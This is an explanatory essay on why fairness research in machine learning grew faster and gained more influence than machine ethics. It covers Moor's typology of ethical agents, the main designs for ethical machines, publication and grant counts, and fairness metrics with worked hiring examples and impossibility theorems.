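# Why fairness in machine learning grew quickly while machine ethics stayed small

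## What are machine ethics and fairness in machine learning?

Machine ethics and fairness in machine learning are two fields of research on the morality of automated decisions. Researchers in machine ethics try to build machines that take moral considerations into account when choosing what to do. Researchers on fairness in machine learning (fairness research, for short) define, measure and try to reduce unjust differences in how automated decisions treat people. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program derives its rule for deciding from examples instead of having a programmer write the rule.

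### Machine ethics

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, were leading founders of machine ethics. In *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson (2007) described the work as "adding an ethical dimension to machines", with the aim of making "the behavior of machines toward human users, and perhaps other machines as well" ethically acceptable. They distinguished it from computer ethics, an older subject that covers questions about how people use computers, such as whether a company may sell its customers' data or a student may copy software.

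In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) described how Colin Allen drove from Texas to California and tried to buy petrol with a card he had not used on the way. The card company's central computer treated a purchase almost 2,000 miles from his home as suspicious and flagged his account, so the pump refused his card. An employee removed the flag after Allen telephoned and explained. The case falls mostly outside computer ethics because nobody had misused a computer, yet a machine had made a decision about a person. Being refused petrol hardly matters, but the three then asked how people would feel if an automated medical system denied a relative a life-saving operation.

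Some authors call machine ethics "machine morality", "artificial morality" or "computational ethics". Misselhorn, in *Artificial Moral Agents*, uses "artificial morality" for the engineering and "machine ethics" for the philosophical questions it raises, while Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, use "machine ethics" for the whole field. An artificial moral agent is a machine that makes moral judgments or acts on them, and is what the engineers hope to build.

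The founders gave three reasons for wanting such machines. First, Anderson and Anderson argued that self-driving cars, household robots and the armed robotic vehicles that the United States Army was then developing would injure people unless someone built an ethical component into them. Second, they thought the public might refuse to let AI research continue if it feared that autonomous machines would behave badly. Third, a programmer who implements an ethical theory has to spell out every step, and the Andersons expected this to expose gaps and contradictions that philosophers had overlooked. Part of the field's purpose was therefore to improve ethics, which researchers could do without deploying a system.

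They also thought machines might do better than people. Humans favour themselves and those close to them, and the Andersons held that engineers could devise an impartial machine. James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, wrote that the human relief effort after Hurricane Katrina had been dangerously incompetent, and that a robotic decision-maker might distribute aid more competently and with less bias. Fairness researchers later started from nearly the opposite expectation.

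### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

Moor also supplied the classification that most later writers start from. He published it in 2006 and restated it for general readers three years later. Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, distinguishes the following:

- An *ethical impact agent* is any machine whose operation has good or bad consequences for people, whether or not anybody intended them. Robot camel jockeys in Qatar are an example, because they reduce the demand for exploited child riders.
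- An *implicit ethical agent* has moral considerations built into its design, usually as matters of safety or security. A cash machine has to pay out the right amount, and it checks that the customer has the funds.
- An *explicit ethical agent* can identify and process ethical information, apply it to a variety of situations and work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. For a clear example Moor had to go to fiction: the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories consult three laws before they act, which tell them to protect humans, obey them and preserve themselves, in that order of priority.
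- A *full ethical agent* makes ethical judgments too, and in addition has consciousness, free will and intentionality (roughly, thoughts that are about something). A normal adult human is one.

Moor recommended explicit agents as the target for research. He thought full agency was too ambitious, at least for the time being, and that to stop at implicit agents was "to be content with too little". He did not think a lack of consciousness ruled out the project, since a chess program plays good chess without it. Anderson and Anderson also aimed for explicit agents. They argued that a machine that reaches correct moral judgments but has no principle to justify them lacks something essential to an ethical agent, and has nothing to guide it in situations its designers did not foresee.

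Tolmeijer and colleagues object that Moor never defines "agent", which leaves room to dispute whether an autopilot belongs on his list at all. Misselhorn doubts that machines of the two weaker kinds are agents, because any moral quality they have comes from their designers and users. Even if both objections are right, the founders of machine ethics still aimed for explicit moral reasoning and regarded well-behaved machines without it as a lesser goal, which is the point that matters most for what follows.

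### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid designs

In *Artificial Morality* (2005), Allen, Smit and Wallach sorted the possible designs for an explicit ethical agent into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid, and these labels have remained in use. One of Misselhorn's cases, a system that cares for an elderly person at home and must decide how insistently to remind her to take her medicine, can illustrate all three.

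In a top-down design the engineer picks an ethical theory and writes it into the software, which then derives what to do in each case. The simplest candidate is hedonistic act utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over displeasure for everyone affected. Anderson and Anderson give the calculation:

Total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability), summed over every affected person.

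Intensity runs from 2 to −2, and duration might be measured in days. Suppose a reminder is certain to irritate the patient mildly (−1) for a tenth of a day and has an 80% chance of sparing her daughter some worry (1) for half a day. The irritation contributes −0.1 and the spared worry contributes 0.4, so the reminder scores 0.3. If silence scores 0, the system gives the reminder.

The arithmetic is trivial, but supplying the numbers is difficult. Somebody must also decide where to stop counting, because, as Misselhorn notes, the consequences of an action have no natural end in space or time. The sum also leaves out the patient's right to be left alone. This is one reason the Andersons themselves preferred a theory with several duties that can override one another, though this theory needs a further procedure for cases where the duties conflict. Asimov's laws work no better as a program. Wallach,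 in *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, asks what a robot should do when two people give it contradictory orders.

A bottom-up design starts without moral rules. The care system would try different ways of giving reminders, receive a reward when people approved, and adjust. Its designers might borrow from evolution or from the way children learn right and wrong. In 2009, Wallach judged that the learning algorithms of the day could not match even a very young child. Misselhorn's objection depends less on the state of the technology. She argues that it is hard to establish when such a system has learned morality, predict what it will do next, or reconstruct why it acted as it did. She would confine bottom-up systems to strictly controlled laboratories.

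Hybrid designs start from a fixed framework of values and let the system learn how to apply them. For the care system, engineers might specify health, privacy and autonomy as values, and the software would learn from each patient how much weight she gives to being left in peace. Misselhorn finds this approach promising but still at an early stage.

Allen, Smit and Wallach also pointed out that different strategies call for different criteria of success. A top-down system succeeds if it applies its theory correctly, and a bottom-up one if people approve of what it has learned. Using different criteria is reasonable, but it means that nobody can directly compare the three kinds of machine to see which works best. A year later, Allen and colleagues described the underlying problem: engineers are very good at building systems for well-specified tasks, but moral behaviour has no clear specification.

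### Fairness in machine learning

Fairness research starts from more ordinary systems. For example, a company might receive job applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women and want a program to choose 320 of them to interview.

The company starts with records of earlier applicants. Each record lists the person's degrees, years of experience and previous employers, along with the answer the company wants the program to learn, such as whether a manager hired the person. These records are the *training data*. A learning algorithm adjusts a formula until its output matches the past answers as closely as possible. The result is a *classifier*, a program that assigns each case to one of a set of classes, here "shortlist" and "reject". Typically the classifier computes a score for each applicant and shortlists everyone above a cut-off.

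Say that it shortlists 200 of the men and 120 of the women, or 20% against 12%. Sex is a *protected attribute*, a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination; race is another. The gap can arise even if nobody at the company wants to discriminate. Deleting the column for sex before training the model may not prevent it, because other columns can stand in for the missing one. A career break, a spell of part-time work or membership of a women's sports team all carry information about an applicant's sex, and the learning algorithm will use any of them that helps it to reproduce the old decisions. If managers used to underrate women, the "correct" answers in the training data contain their misjudgments, and a classifier that fits those answers well will repeat them. The formula may also be less accurate for women because there were so few of them among earlier applicants.

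The gap between 20% and 12% does not by itself show injustice. Fewer of the women in this pool may have had the licence that the job requires, or they may have had it just as often and the classifier passed over qualified women more than qualified men. Researchers therefore have to say which comparison matters, and they express each answer as a *fairness metric*, a formula that scores a decision system by comparing its outcomes or errors across groups, or by checking that it treats similar individuals alike. They then try to improve the score by correcting the training data, adding a constraint to the learning algorithm, or moving the cut-off.

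### Reasoning and effect

Machine ethics studies the moral reasoning of a machine, while fairness research studies the effect of a decision rule on people. Moral reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair outcome. If the company drew its 320 names from a hat, men and women would have the same chance of an interview without any moral reasoning. A program could also reason correctly from an excellent principle of equal treatment and still shortlist too few women, because it takes the managers' old ratings as facts about the applicants, and those ratings understate what the women had done.

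If one researcher from each field visited the company, the machine ethicist would ask how the program ought to deliberate. She would want to know what an employer owes an applicant whose career stopped because of illness, whether a rejected candidate has a claim to an honest explanation, and what should happen when that claim conflicts with a referee's confidentiality. She would try to represent such duties in the software so that it could weigh them and cite a principle for each decision. The fairness researcher could leave the program as it is. He would need a list of applicants with their sex, the decisions, and if possible some record of who turned out to be good at the job. He could then compare the results for men and women the same afternoon, without a view on whether machines can be moral agents.

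The two fields also call for different kinds of evidence. Moor considered testing a machine's ethical competence by comparing its decisions with those of humans or by asking it to justify its own. Since humans often disagree about ethics, he thought justifications would be more credible evidence. But someone then has to judge whether each justification is good. Fairness researchers also make a contestable judgment when they choose a metric, but they make it only once, and anyone who accepts the metric can check the result.

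In Moor's scheme, the hiring classifier is an ethical impact agent, the weakest kind. If the engineers limit the gap between the rates for men and women, it becomes an implicit ethical agent, which Moor considered too modest a goal. He did recognize how much even ethical impact agents could affect people. He imagined a program that compares dates by the last two digits of the year. It gives correct answers until the end of 1999 and wrong ones afterwards, so its effects on people turn from good to bad although the program has not changed. A hiring model can go wrong in the same way when a different population starts to apply.

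The two fields overlapped in subject matter and differed mostly in the question each asked about it. Allen and colleagues wanted artificial moral agents to protect civil rights, and Tolmeijer and colleagues list credit assessment, a standard case in fairness research, among the human jobs whose automation makes machine ethics necessary.

Machine ethics came first. Mitchell Waldrop used the phrase in *AI Magazine* in 1987, and the Andersons presented a paper called *Towards Machine Ethics* at a workshop in 2004. A symposium followed in 2005, and AAAI (2005), the American society for AI research, lists 19 papers for it. Allen and Wallach's book *Moral Machines* appeared in 2009 and a Cambridge University Press anthology in 2011. Fairness research had forerunners but began to grow in about 2014, and by 2018 it had its own conference, now called FAccT. Machine ethics had a head start of roughly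 a decade, yet it stayed small while fairness research became a major subfield within a few years. The usual explanations are that fairness researchers had definitions they could measure, visible harm from systems already in use, a body of anti-discrimination law and a dedicated conference. Which of these, if any, made fairness research grow faster, and did the same causes make it influential?

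## How large is the gap, in size and in influence?

The gap between machine ethics and fairness research is in both size and influence. A field's size is the number of papers and researchers in it. Its influence is what outsiders do with its work, such as when a funder pays for it, a government cites it or a company adopts it. A field can have one without the other. For example, philosophers could write thousands of papers on a question that no regulator ever takes up. Grants are a sign of influence because funders outside the field award them, but they also increase the field's size a few years later by paying for more papers.

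### Papers and researchers

The most careful count of machine ethics covers only systems that somebody built or described in enough detail for others to build. Tolmeijer and colleagues searched eight databases for papers that combined the word "implementation" with any of seven phrases, among them "machine ethics", "artificial morality" and "roboethics". They got 706 hits, probably including duplicates, and 37 papers met their criteria. They then checked related work and other papers by the same first authors until they found nothing new, which brought the total to 49 papers describing 48 machines. The count excludes purely theoretical papers, whole books and theses, so it omits much of what philosophers wrote about artificial moral agents.

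Machine ethics did grow. Of the 49 papers, one dates from 1994, one from 2003, 19 from the ten years between 2004 and 2013, and 28 from the five years between 2014 and 2018. The field was therefore expanding in the same years as fairness research, but even in its busiest year, 2017, only ten of these papers appeared.

In *15 Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Lenders and Oloo (2024) searched for fairness research in Web of Science (a general index of scientific papers), the legal database HeinOnline, and the proceedings of FAccT and AIES, two conferences on the ethics of AI. They got 6,027 hits and kept 1,570 papers after reading the titles, and the abstracts where a title left them in doubt. These papers come from computer science and law and include legal commentary and literature reviews as well as new algorithms.

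The ratio of 1,570 to 49 is about 32 to 1, which exaggerates the gap because only the machine ethics count excludes theory. *Software Fairness* (Soremekun, Papadakis and colleagues, 2022) offers a closer match, since it counts only papers that treat fairness as a property of software that an engineer can specify, test or repair. The researchers gathered 420 papers from 64 venues and kept 164, a little over three times the machine ethics figure. Their search favoured software engineering and probably missed some fairness papers that propose a working method, so the true ratio for comparable work is likely to be higher than three.

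Counts of people are harder to find. Tolmeijer and colleagues sent a draft of their survey to 45 researchers whose machines they had classified. FAccT (2026) needed 640 reviewers and 126 area chairs, who supervise the reviewers, for one year's submissions, and its organisers had hoped for more. The 45 probably leave out many co-authors, and some of FAccT's reviewers have never worked on a fairness metric. The figures suggest a difference in scale, but they count groups too different to support a ratio.

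### When fairness research grew

Fairness research had no lead before 2017, at least on the narrower counts. Only 12 of the 164 papers in the software fairness survey predate 2017, compared with 36 of the 49 machine ethics papers. This makes it hard to argue that fairness research became the larger field because it started out larger. It doesn't prove that machine ethics was ahead, because the two surveys used different criteria.

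*A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, a report on a March 2018 workshop of about 50 experts in Philadelphia, describes how fairness and transparency grew within two years from a niche with "a trickle of papers" each year into a major subfield of machine learning with its own conference. This is an insider's impression, but the dates agree with those of Soremekun and colleagues, who found that 152 (93%) of the 164 papers they examined appeared from 2017 onwards. Despite this growth, the workshop's organisers wrote that the understanding of basic questions, such as what fairness should mean, was still in its infancy.

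A study from the same year could give the opposite impression. Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research*, searched the titles of 110,108 papers from leading conferences and journals for ethics-related words. They concluded that the main venues had paid ethics little attention. In 2017, six large AI and robotics conferences had 24 matches in total, and none had much more than one per hundred titles.

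The boom in fairness research hardly shows in the study because its search terms included "moral", "ethics", "privacy", "racist" and "machine bias", but neither "fairness" nor "discrimination". A paper titled "Fair classification under a budget" would not have matched. The study is more informative about machine ethics, since papers in that field often have "moral" or "ethics" in their titles. Even including papers on privacy, security and unemployment, there were only 24 matches.

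Two further weaknesses limit the conclusion. Titles catch only a small part of what papers discuss. An ethics word that appeared in an abstract had about a 12% chance of also appearing in the title. Some of the matches also look spurious. In one group of engineering journals, Prates and colleagues counted roughly one match for every three titles in 1992, which is hard to believe for journals on topics like fuzzy systems and neural networks. "Law" is on the list, and engineers write about control laws, so some irrelevant papers probably survived the manual check.

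The growth has continued. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index, counts accepted papers on responsible AI at FAccT, AIES and four general AI conferences. The term covers fairness, privacy, transparency and safety. The total was 1,521 in 2025, up from 1,278 in 2024, and *Responsible AI* (2025) gives 992 for 2023. Fairness and bias accounted for 462 of the papers in 2025, 13% more than the year before, while security and safety accounted for 641. The subtopics overlap, and machine ethics is not one of them, so the breakdown doesn't show how many papers it contributed, if any.

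These totals partly reflect the growth of AI research as a whole. At the four general conferences, responsible AI made up about 8% of accepted papers in 2025, and Stanford HAI describes that share as flat since 2019. If fairness followed the same pattern, it has only kept pace with AI research since then. The earlier increase, from about 2016 to 2019, is the one that needs a special explanation.

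FAccT has grown faster than that in the last two years. In 2025 it received 812 submissions, up from 725 in 2024, and accepted 218. In 2026 it received 985 and accepted 325. Some of the rise in acceptances comes from a new procedure that lets authors revise and resubmit a paper, through which 216 of the 325 were accepted. FAccT's programme is also broader than fairness research, strictly defined. Only 32 of the accepted papers were mainly about developing and deploying systems, and another 30 were mainly about normative foundations, which might include machine ethics.

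### How search terms create or hide a gap

All the literature counts depend on the search terms and the database. Tolmeijer and colleagues got 18 hits from Web of Science and 247 from Springer Link with the same query. Lenders and Oloo at first also searched for "bias in Machine Learning", but they dropped the phrase when it returned too many papers, since "bias" is also a mathematical term with no moral meaning. If they had kept it and not screened the results, fairness research would have looked much bigger. Dropping it may have excluded papers that discuss unjust treatment but call it only "bias".

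In a keyword search, a paper's labels also determine which field it counts toward. An engineer who builds one of Moor's implicit ethical agents may write "fairness" in her abstract and never "machine ethics", so the search counts her paper as fairness research. This problem affects machine ethics more because the field goes by several names, and a search that omits one misses the papers that use it.

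The gap in size can disappear with different search terms. *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (Karthikeyan and Boudourides, 2026) compared 9,694 publications on robot rights and the moral status of machines with 8,769 on bias mitigation. By this count, the more speculative literature is slightly larger.

However, their 9,694 publications are not a count of machine ethics research. Research on moral status is about whether a machine could be a *moral patient*, something that people can wrong, for instance by switching it off, whereas machine ethics is about machines as moral *agents*. Someone can think that a care robot should weigh its patient's privacy against her health without thinking that the robot has rights. The comparison applies to machine ethics only by analogy, in that both subjects centre on the machine and draw on moral philosophy.

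The figure may also be unreliable for its own subject, moral status. *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* (2021), a literature review on much the same question, attributes 82 items, or 28% of its total, to philosophers or ethicists, which implies a total of about 290. Karthikeyan and Boudourides's corpus is 33 times as large. The review reports that academic interest was growing exponentially, but growth alone would explain the difference only if the literature had doubled every year for five years. Their corpus on bias is only 5.6 times as large as the one Lenders and Oloo screened. Wide searches therefore seem to inflate the count for moral status much more than the count for fairness.

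| Count for machine ethics or moral status | Count for fairness | Fairness papers per paper on the other subject |
|---|---|---|
| 49 on machine ethics implementations (Tolmeijer and colleagues) | 1,570 in computer science and law (Lenders and Oloo) | 32 |
| 49 on machine ethics implementations (Tolmeijer and colleagues) | 164 on fairness as a software property (Soremekun and colleagues) | 3.3 |
| About 290 on moral status (*The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*) | 1,570 in computer science and law (Lenders and Oloo) | 5.4 |
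| 9,694 on robot rights and moral status (Karthikeyan and Boudourides) | 8,769 on bias mitigation (Karthikeyan and Boudourides) | 0.9 |

Karthikeyan and Boudourides made both counts themselves, which is an advantage. But in explaining their method, they mention only "large-scale bibliographic databases" and do not list their search terms, so a reader cannot tell how many of the papers are on the subject. Fairness research is ahead in both comparisons that use an actual count of machine ethics research. It is probably several times larger, but the evidence is too weak to give an exact number.

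### Grants and policy documents

Karthikeyan and Boudourides are more useful on influence, because they also counted the grants and policy documents connected with each set of papers. The publications on robot rights and moral status had 1,384 unique grants and 136 policy documents. Those on bias mitigation had 3,808 unique grants and 902 policy documents. Dividing by the number of publications gives:

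- Unique grants per publication: 1,384 / 9,694 = 0.143 for robot rights and moral status, against 3,808 / 8,769 = 0.434 for bias mitigation.
- Policy documents per publication: 136 / 9,694 = 0.014 for robot rights and moral status, against 902 / 8,769 = 0.103 for bias mitigation.

There was one grant for every seven papers on moral status and one for every 2.3 papers on bias. There was one policy document for every 71 papers on moral status and roughly one for every ten on bias. Per paper, bias research had three times as many grants and seven times as many policy documents. The grant ratio is still about three when total grants (1,591 against 4,467) are counted instead of unique ones. The funding gap persisted through most of the period but narrowed in the final year, when grants per paper on bias fell from their earlier peak.

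If the two literatures are about equal in size, size cannot explain why governments and other policy bodies take up fairness research so much more than machine ethics. This is the main reason to treat influence as a separate outcome. Whatever multiplied the number of fairness papers may not be what got them into policy documents.

Karthikeyan and Boudourides argue that AI ethics has a "blind spot", because scholars give hypothetical machines as much attention as documented harm to people. They also write that research on such harm remains comparatively underfunded. But by their own figures, funders have supported bias research much more heavily per paper than research on robot rights.

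The per-paper ratios depend on the accuracy of the corpora. If only about 1,320 of the 9,694 publications were really about the moral status of machines, and all 136 policy documents belonged to those, the two policy ratios would be equal. This is more plausible than it may sound, since the 2021 review implies only about 290 items. Bias research would then be more than six times the size of research on moral status, assuming the bias corpus is accurate, so the fields would still differ greatly in size, but not in policy documents per paper.

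The analogy between robot rights and machine ethics is weakest for grants. A philosopher can write about robot rights without equipment or staff, but an engineer needs both to build a prototype. Machine ethics includes such engineers, so it may well attract more grants per paper than robot rights. Some of its applications also interest governments directly. Part of the funding for the survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues came from armasuisse, through the drone and robotics centre of the Swiss defence department. The figures for robot rights could therefore understate the influence of machine ethics.

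Policy documents are an imperfect measure of influence for fairness research too. An official may cite a paper for background or to reject it, so a citation does not show that the paper changed a rule.

### Use in companies

The advantage of fairness research looks smaller in the evidence from companies than in the policy figures. Stanford HAI and the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed business leaders in several regions, though not in China, about the risks of AI. In 2025, 30% of respondents considered equity and fairness a relevant risk, down from 34% in 2024, and 22% said their organisation was actively mitigating it, down from 29%. More were working on inaccuracy (71%) and cybersecurity (61%). The answers are self-reported, and a company can say it mitigates unfairness without computing a fairness metric.

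The survey's list of 15 risks has no entry for whether a system can recognise or weigh moral considerations. The nearest entry, "autonomous/unintended system actions", is new in the 2025 survey, and a company could address it with access controls and no moral reasoning. Some companies may still use machine ethics, but most of the 48 machines would have been difficult to adopt because their authors seldom published the source code and often gave only a sketch of the design.

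## What did measurable definitions do for fairness research?

One common explanation is that fairness research grew because researchers could write fairness as a formula and compute it. Most of the formulas are short and need only three facts about each person.

### The main definitions

In the formulas below, G is a person's group (a or b), Ŷ is the decision (1 if the system shortlists her, 0 if it rejects her) and Y is the fact the system is built to predict (1 if she is qualified, 0 if she is not). The vertical bar means "among people with", so P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) is the probability that the system shortlists a member of group a.

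- *Demographic parity*: P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b). The system shortlists the same share of each group.
- *Equalized odds*: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = b), for both y = 1 and y = 0. Qualified people have the same chance of an interview in both groups (the *true positive rate*), and so do unqualified people (the *false positive rate*).
- *Equal opportunity*: the same equation for y = 1 only, so that just the true positive rates have to match.
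- *Equal precision*, or predictive parity: P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = b). The same share of each group's shortlist is qualified. *Calibration* is the corresponding condition for a score S: P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = b), for every value s.
- *Individual fairness*: D(M(u), M(v)) ≤ d(u, v), for every pair of people u and v. Here d says how different two people are for the purpose at hand, on a scale from 0 to 1, M(u) is the set of chances that the system gives to u, and D is the distance between two such sets. If two applicants differ by 0.1, their chances of an interview may differ by at most ten percentage points.

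*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) introduced equalized odds and equal opportunity to fix two faults in demographic parity. A company can satisfy demographic parity by choosing the best candidates from one group and random candidates from the other, as long as it selects the same percentage of each group. And if the groups have different *base rates*, meaning different shares of qualified people, demographic parity rules out a perfect classifier. Equalized odds always permits one, which made fairness compatible with accuracy, the ordinary goal of machine learning.

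Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) introduced individual fairness in *Fairness Through Awareness*. Its formula is as exact as the others, but nobody can compute it until someone has decided how similar each pair of applicants is. Dwork and colleagues suggested that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might supply the similarity measure d and leave it open to public debate. They admitted that justifying access to such a measure was among the most challenging parts of their framework. *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* points out that whoever defines the measure seems to have to answer a hard question about fairness first.

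The difficulty of measuring how similar two people are seems to have affected which metrics researchers used. In *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022) surveyed 341 papers on methods for reducing bias, 324 of which reported experiments. The difference between groups' selection rates, which measures demographic parity, appeared in 136 papers, and equal opportunity appeared in 91. The one similarity-based metric on their list of popular metrics appeared in seven. It checks whether two people who are identical except for the protected attribute get the same decision, so it doesn't require measuring how similar other people are.

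These definitions competed within one field, under the same laws and amid the same scandals, so comparing them provides some evidence about the effect of measurability in particular. The test is imperfect because the metric with seven papers is rare despite being easy to compute. Researchers also paid attention to the harder idea, as the paper by Dwork and colleagues is among the most cited in the survey.

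Individual fairness is easier to apply where an industry already measures how alike two people are. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) measures similarity with an actuarial risk score, an estimate of a policyholder's expected losses, and checks how sharply premiums change between similar people. This makes individual fairness computable, but the moral question becomes whether the score itself is fair. If the score overestimates what one group will cost, higher premiums for that group will pass the test.

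### A hiring example

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for a job that requires a licence. The base rate, the share of applicants who have the licence, is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. A classifier shortlists 60% of the licensed applicants in each group, and 80% of the people it shortlists from each group are licensed.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
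| Qualified | 500 | 200 |
| Qualified and shortlisted | 300 | 120 |
| Unqualified and shortlisted | 75 | 30 |
| Total shortlisted | 375 | 150 |
| True positive rate | 60% | 60% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 15% | 3.75% |

This classifier satisfies equal opportunity and equal precision. It violates demographic parity because it shortlists 37.5% of group A and 15% of group B. It also violates equalized odds because unqualified members of group A are four times as likely to get an interview as unqualified members of group B.

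The last gap follows from the other numbers. Let p be the base rate, TPR the true positive rate, FPR the false positive rate and PPV the precision. Out of N applicants, pN are qualified and the classifier shortlists TPR × pN of them. For each of these it also shortlists (1 − PPV)/PPV unqualified people, which at 80% precision means one for every four. Dividing by the (1 − p)N unqualified applicants gives an identity that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used to connect the metrics:

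FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

- Group A: 0.5/0.5 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.6 = 0.15
- Group B: 0.2/0.8 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.6 = 0.0375

Only p/(1 − p) differs between the groups. It is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, so the false positive rates differ by a factor of four.

The company could try to close the gap, but each fix would create a different one. If it raised the false positive rate in group B to 15% and still found 60% of the qualified people there, it would shortlist 120 qualified and 120 unqualified applicants, and precision in that group would fall to 50%. If it lowered the rate in group A to 3.75% and kept precision at 80%, it could shortlist only 75 of the 500 qualified people there, or 15%, while qualified people in group B would still have a 60% chance. To reach demographic parity by shortlisting 375 people from group B, the company would have to include at least 175 who lack the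 licence.

### The impossibility results

Chouldechova concluded more generally that if base rates differ between groups and precision is equal, the false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal. (The false negative rate is the share of qualified people whom the classifier rejects, or 1 − TPR.) She wrote about COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In her data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so any cut-off with equal precision had to produce different error rates for the two groups. In hiring, a false positive gives an unqualified person an interview, but in court it can lead to a harsher penalty for someone who would not have reoffended.

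Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores. They set three conditions:

- Scores mean what they claim in each group, so that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 are qualified.
- Qualified people have the same average score in both groups.
- Unqualified people have the same average score in both groups.

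Only two kinds of case satisfy all three. Either the groups have equal base rates, or the system predicts perfectly.

The hiring example shows why. Let x be the average score of qualified people in a group and z the average score of unqualified people. If each score equals the share of people with that score who are qualified, the group's average score equals its base rate p, so px + (1 − p)z = p, or z = (1 − x) × p/(1 − p). This gives z = 1 − x for group A, where p = 0.5, and z = 0.25(1 − x) for group B, where p = 0.2. If x and z are the same in both groups, both equations hold only when x = 1 and z = 0, so every qualified applicant must get a score of 1 and every unqualified applicant a score of 0.

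Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a system can nearly satisfy all three conditions only if it predicts almost perfectly or the groups have nearly equal base rates. A company therefore cannot avoid the conflict by asking for near-equality instead. Going back to human managers would not help either, because the theorem covers any method of assigning scores.

### From a moral worry to a machine-learning paper

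Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, show how a metric turned concern about discrimination into a technical problem. Their first paragraph describes media attention to systems that discriminate when allocating loans or jobs. Two pages later, the problem is

minimise err(h) subject to Mμ(h) ≤ c.

Here h is a classifier and err(h) is the share of cases it gets wrong. The inequality states the fairness requirement. For demographic parity, μ(h) lists the selection rates of each group and of all applicants together, M takes the difference between each group's rate and the overall rate, and c sets the largest difference allowed. Agarwal and colleagues describe demographic parity as a stronger version of the four-fifths rule in US hiring guidelines, but the mathematics does not depend on that connection. Equalized odds can be written in the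 same form, but calibration and equal precision cannot, because they sort people by the classifier's own output.

Agarwal and colleagues' method trains classifiers with an ordinary learning algorithm that needs no information about the fairness requirement. After training a classifier, the method checks which part of the requirement the classifier violates most. If too many people from group A are on the shortlist, it raises the penalty for shortlisting members of group A, lowers it for group B, and trains another classifier with the new penalties. Agarwal and colleagues analyse this as a game between one player who chooses classifiers and another who sets penalties. The rounds end when neither player could gain much by choosing differently, and the final system picks at random among the classifiers from all the rounds.

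Measurable definitions let researchers prove theorems about fair classifiers. One theorem limits the number of rounds a training algorithm needs. Another shows that, with high probability, the resulting classifier is almost as accurate as the best one that meets the fairness requirement, and that the gap in accuracy shrinks as the training data grow.

They tested their method on four public datasets against three earlier methods, two from 2012 and one by Hardt and colleagues. Their method generally matched or beat the others. On most of the data, nearly all the methods removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy. The paper ends with two unsolved problems: what to do when the protected attribute is missing during training, and how to trade accuracy against several definitions of fairness at once.

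The paper therefore had a dataset, a constraint, a theorem, a trade-off and a baseline to beat, and it left the next researcher a new baseline, two open problems and code. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on methods for reducing bias, describes how the method works in Fairlearn, a free software toolkit. The underlying learning algorithm only has to support two standard operations, training and prediction, so a student could add a fairness constraint to an existing classifier without reading the proofs.

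Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, divided among four racial groups, to calculate how much profit a lender would keep under each rule. A single cut-off for everyone kept 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Equalized odds was expensive because the scores predicted default less accurately for minorities, and the rule forced the lender to classify everyone as poorly as the group hardest to classify. Other researchers could then try to reduce the estimated cost of each definition.

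### Shared datasets and the timing of the growth

Much of this work used three public datasets. In the survey by Hort and colleagues, 77% of the papers with experiments used Adult, 51% used COMPAS and 30% used German Credit. Adult contains records of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. *FFB* (2023), a benchmark of fairness methods, describes COMPAS as records of criminal defendants, used to predict who will reoffend within two years, and German Credit as records of people who applied for credit at a German bank.

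*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) attributes the popularity of datasets such as Adult mostly to their use in early or famous work, which gave later researchers an incentive to use them too. The datasets also record protected attributes and have different base rates across groups, the condition under which the definitions conflict. But they are poor evidence about real decisions. The task in Adult is to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 in 1994, which no bank or employer needs to know, and research cited by Hort and colleagues found that measured fairness on Adult depends on the choice of income threshold.

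Results from papers that used the same dataset were not always directly comparable. Agarwal and colleagues used 7,918 records from the COMPAS data and Chouldechova used 6,150, although both included only black and white defendants. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), a review of the field, gives the size as 6,167. Of the 324 papers with experiments, 92 did not say how they split their data into training and test sets. Fairness research apparently did not need a strict benchmark to grow, since common data and a few formulas were enough for researchers to build on one another's work.

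Measurable definitions also let researchers work on fairness without studying any particular institution. Lenders and Oloo found that only 12% of fairness papers in 2016 and 28% in 2023 focused on a specific domain such as health or employment. Many papers tested a method on COMPAS but did not otherwise engage with criminal justice. This made the field easy to enter, but the lack of attention to particular institutions is also one of its weaknesses.

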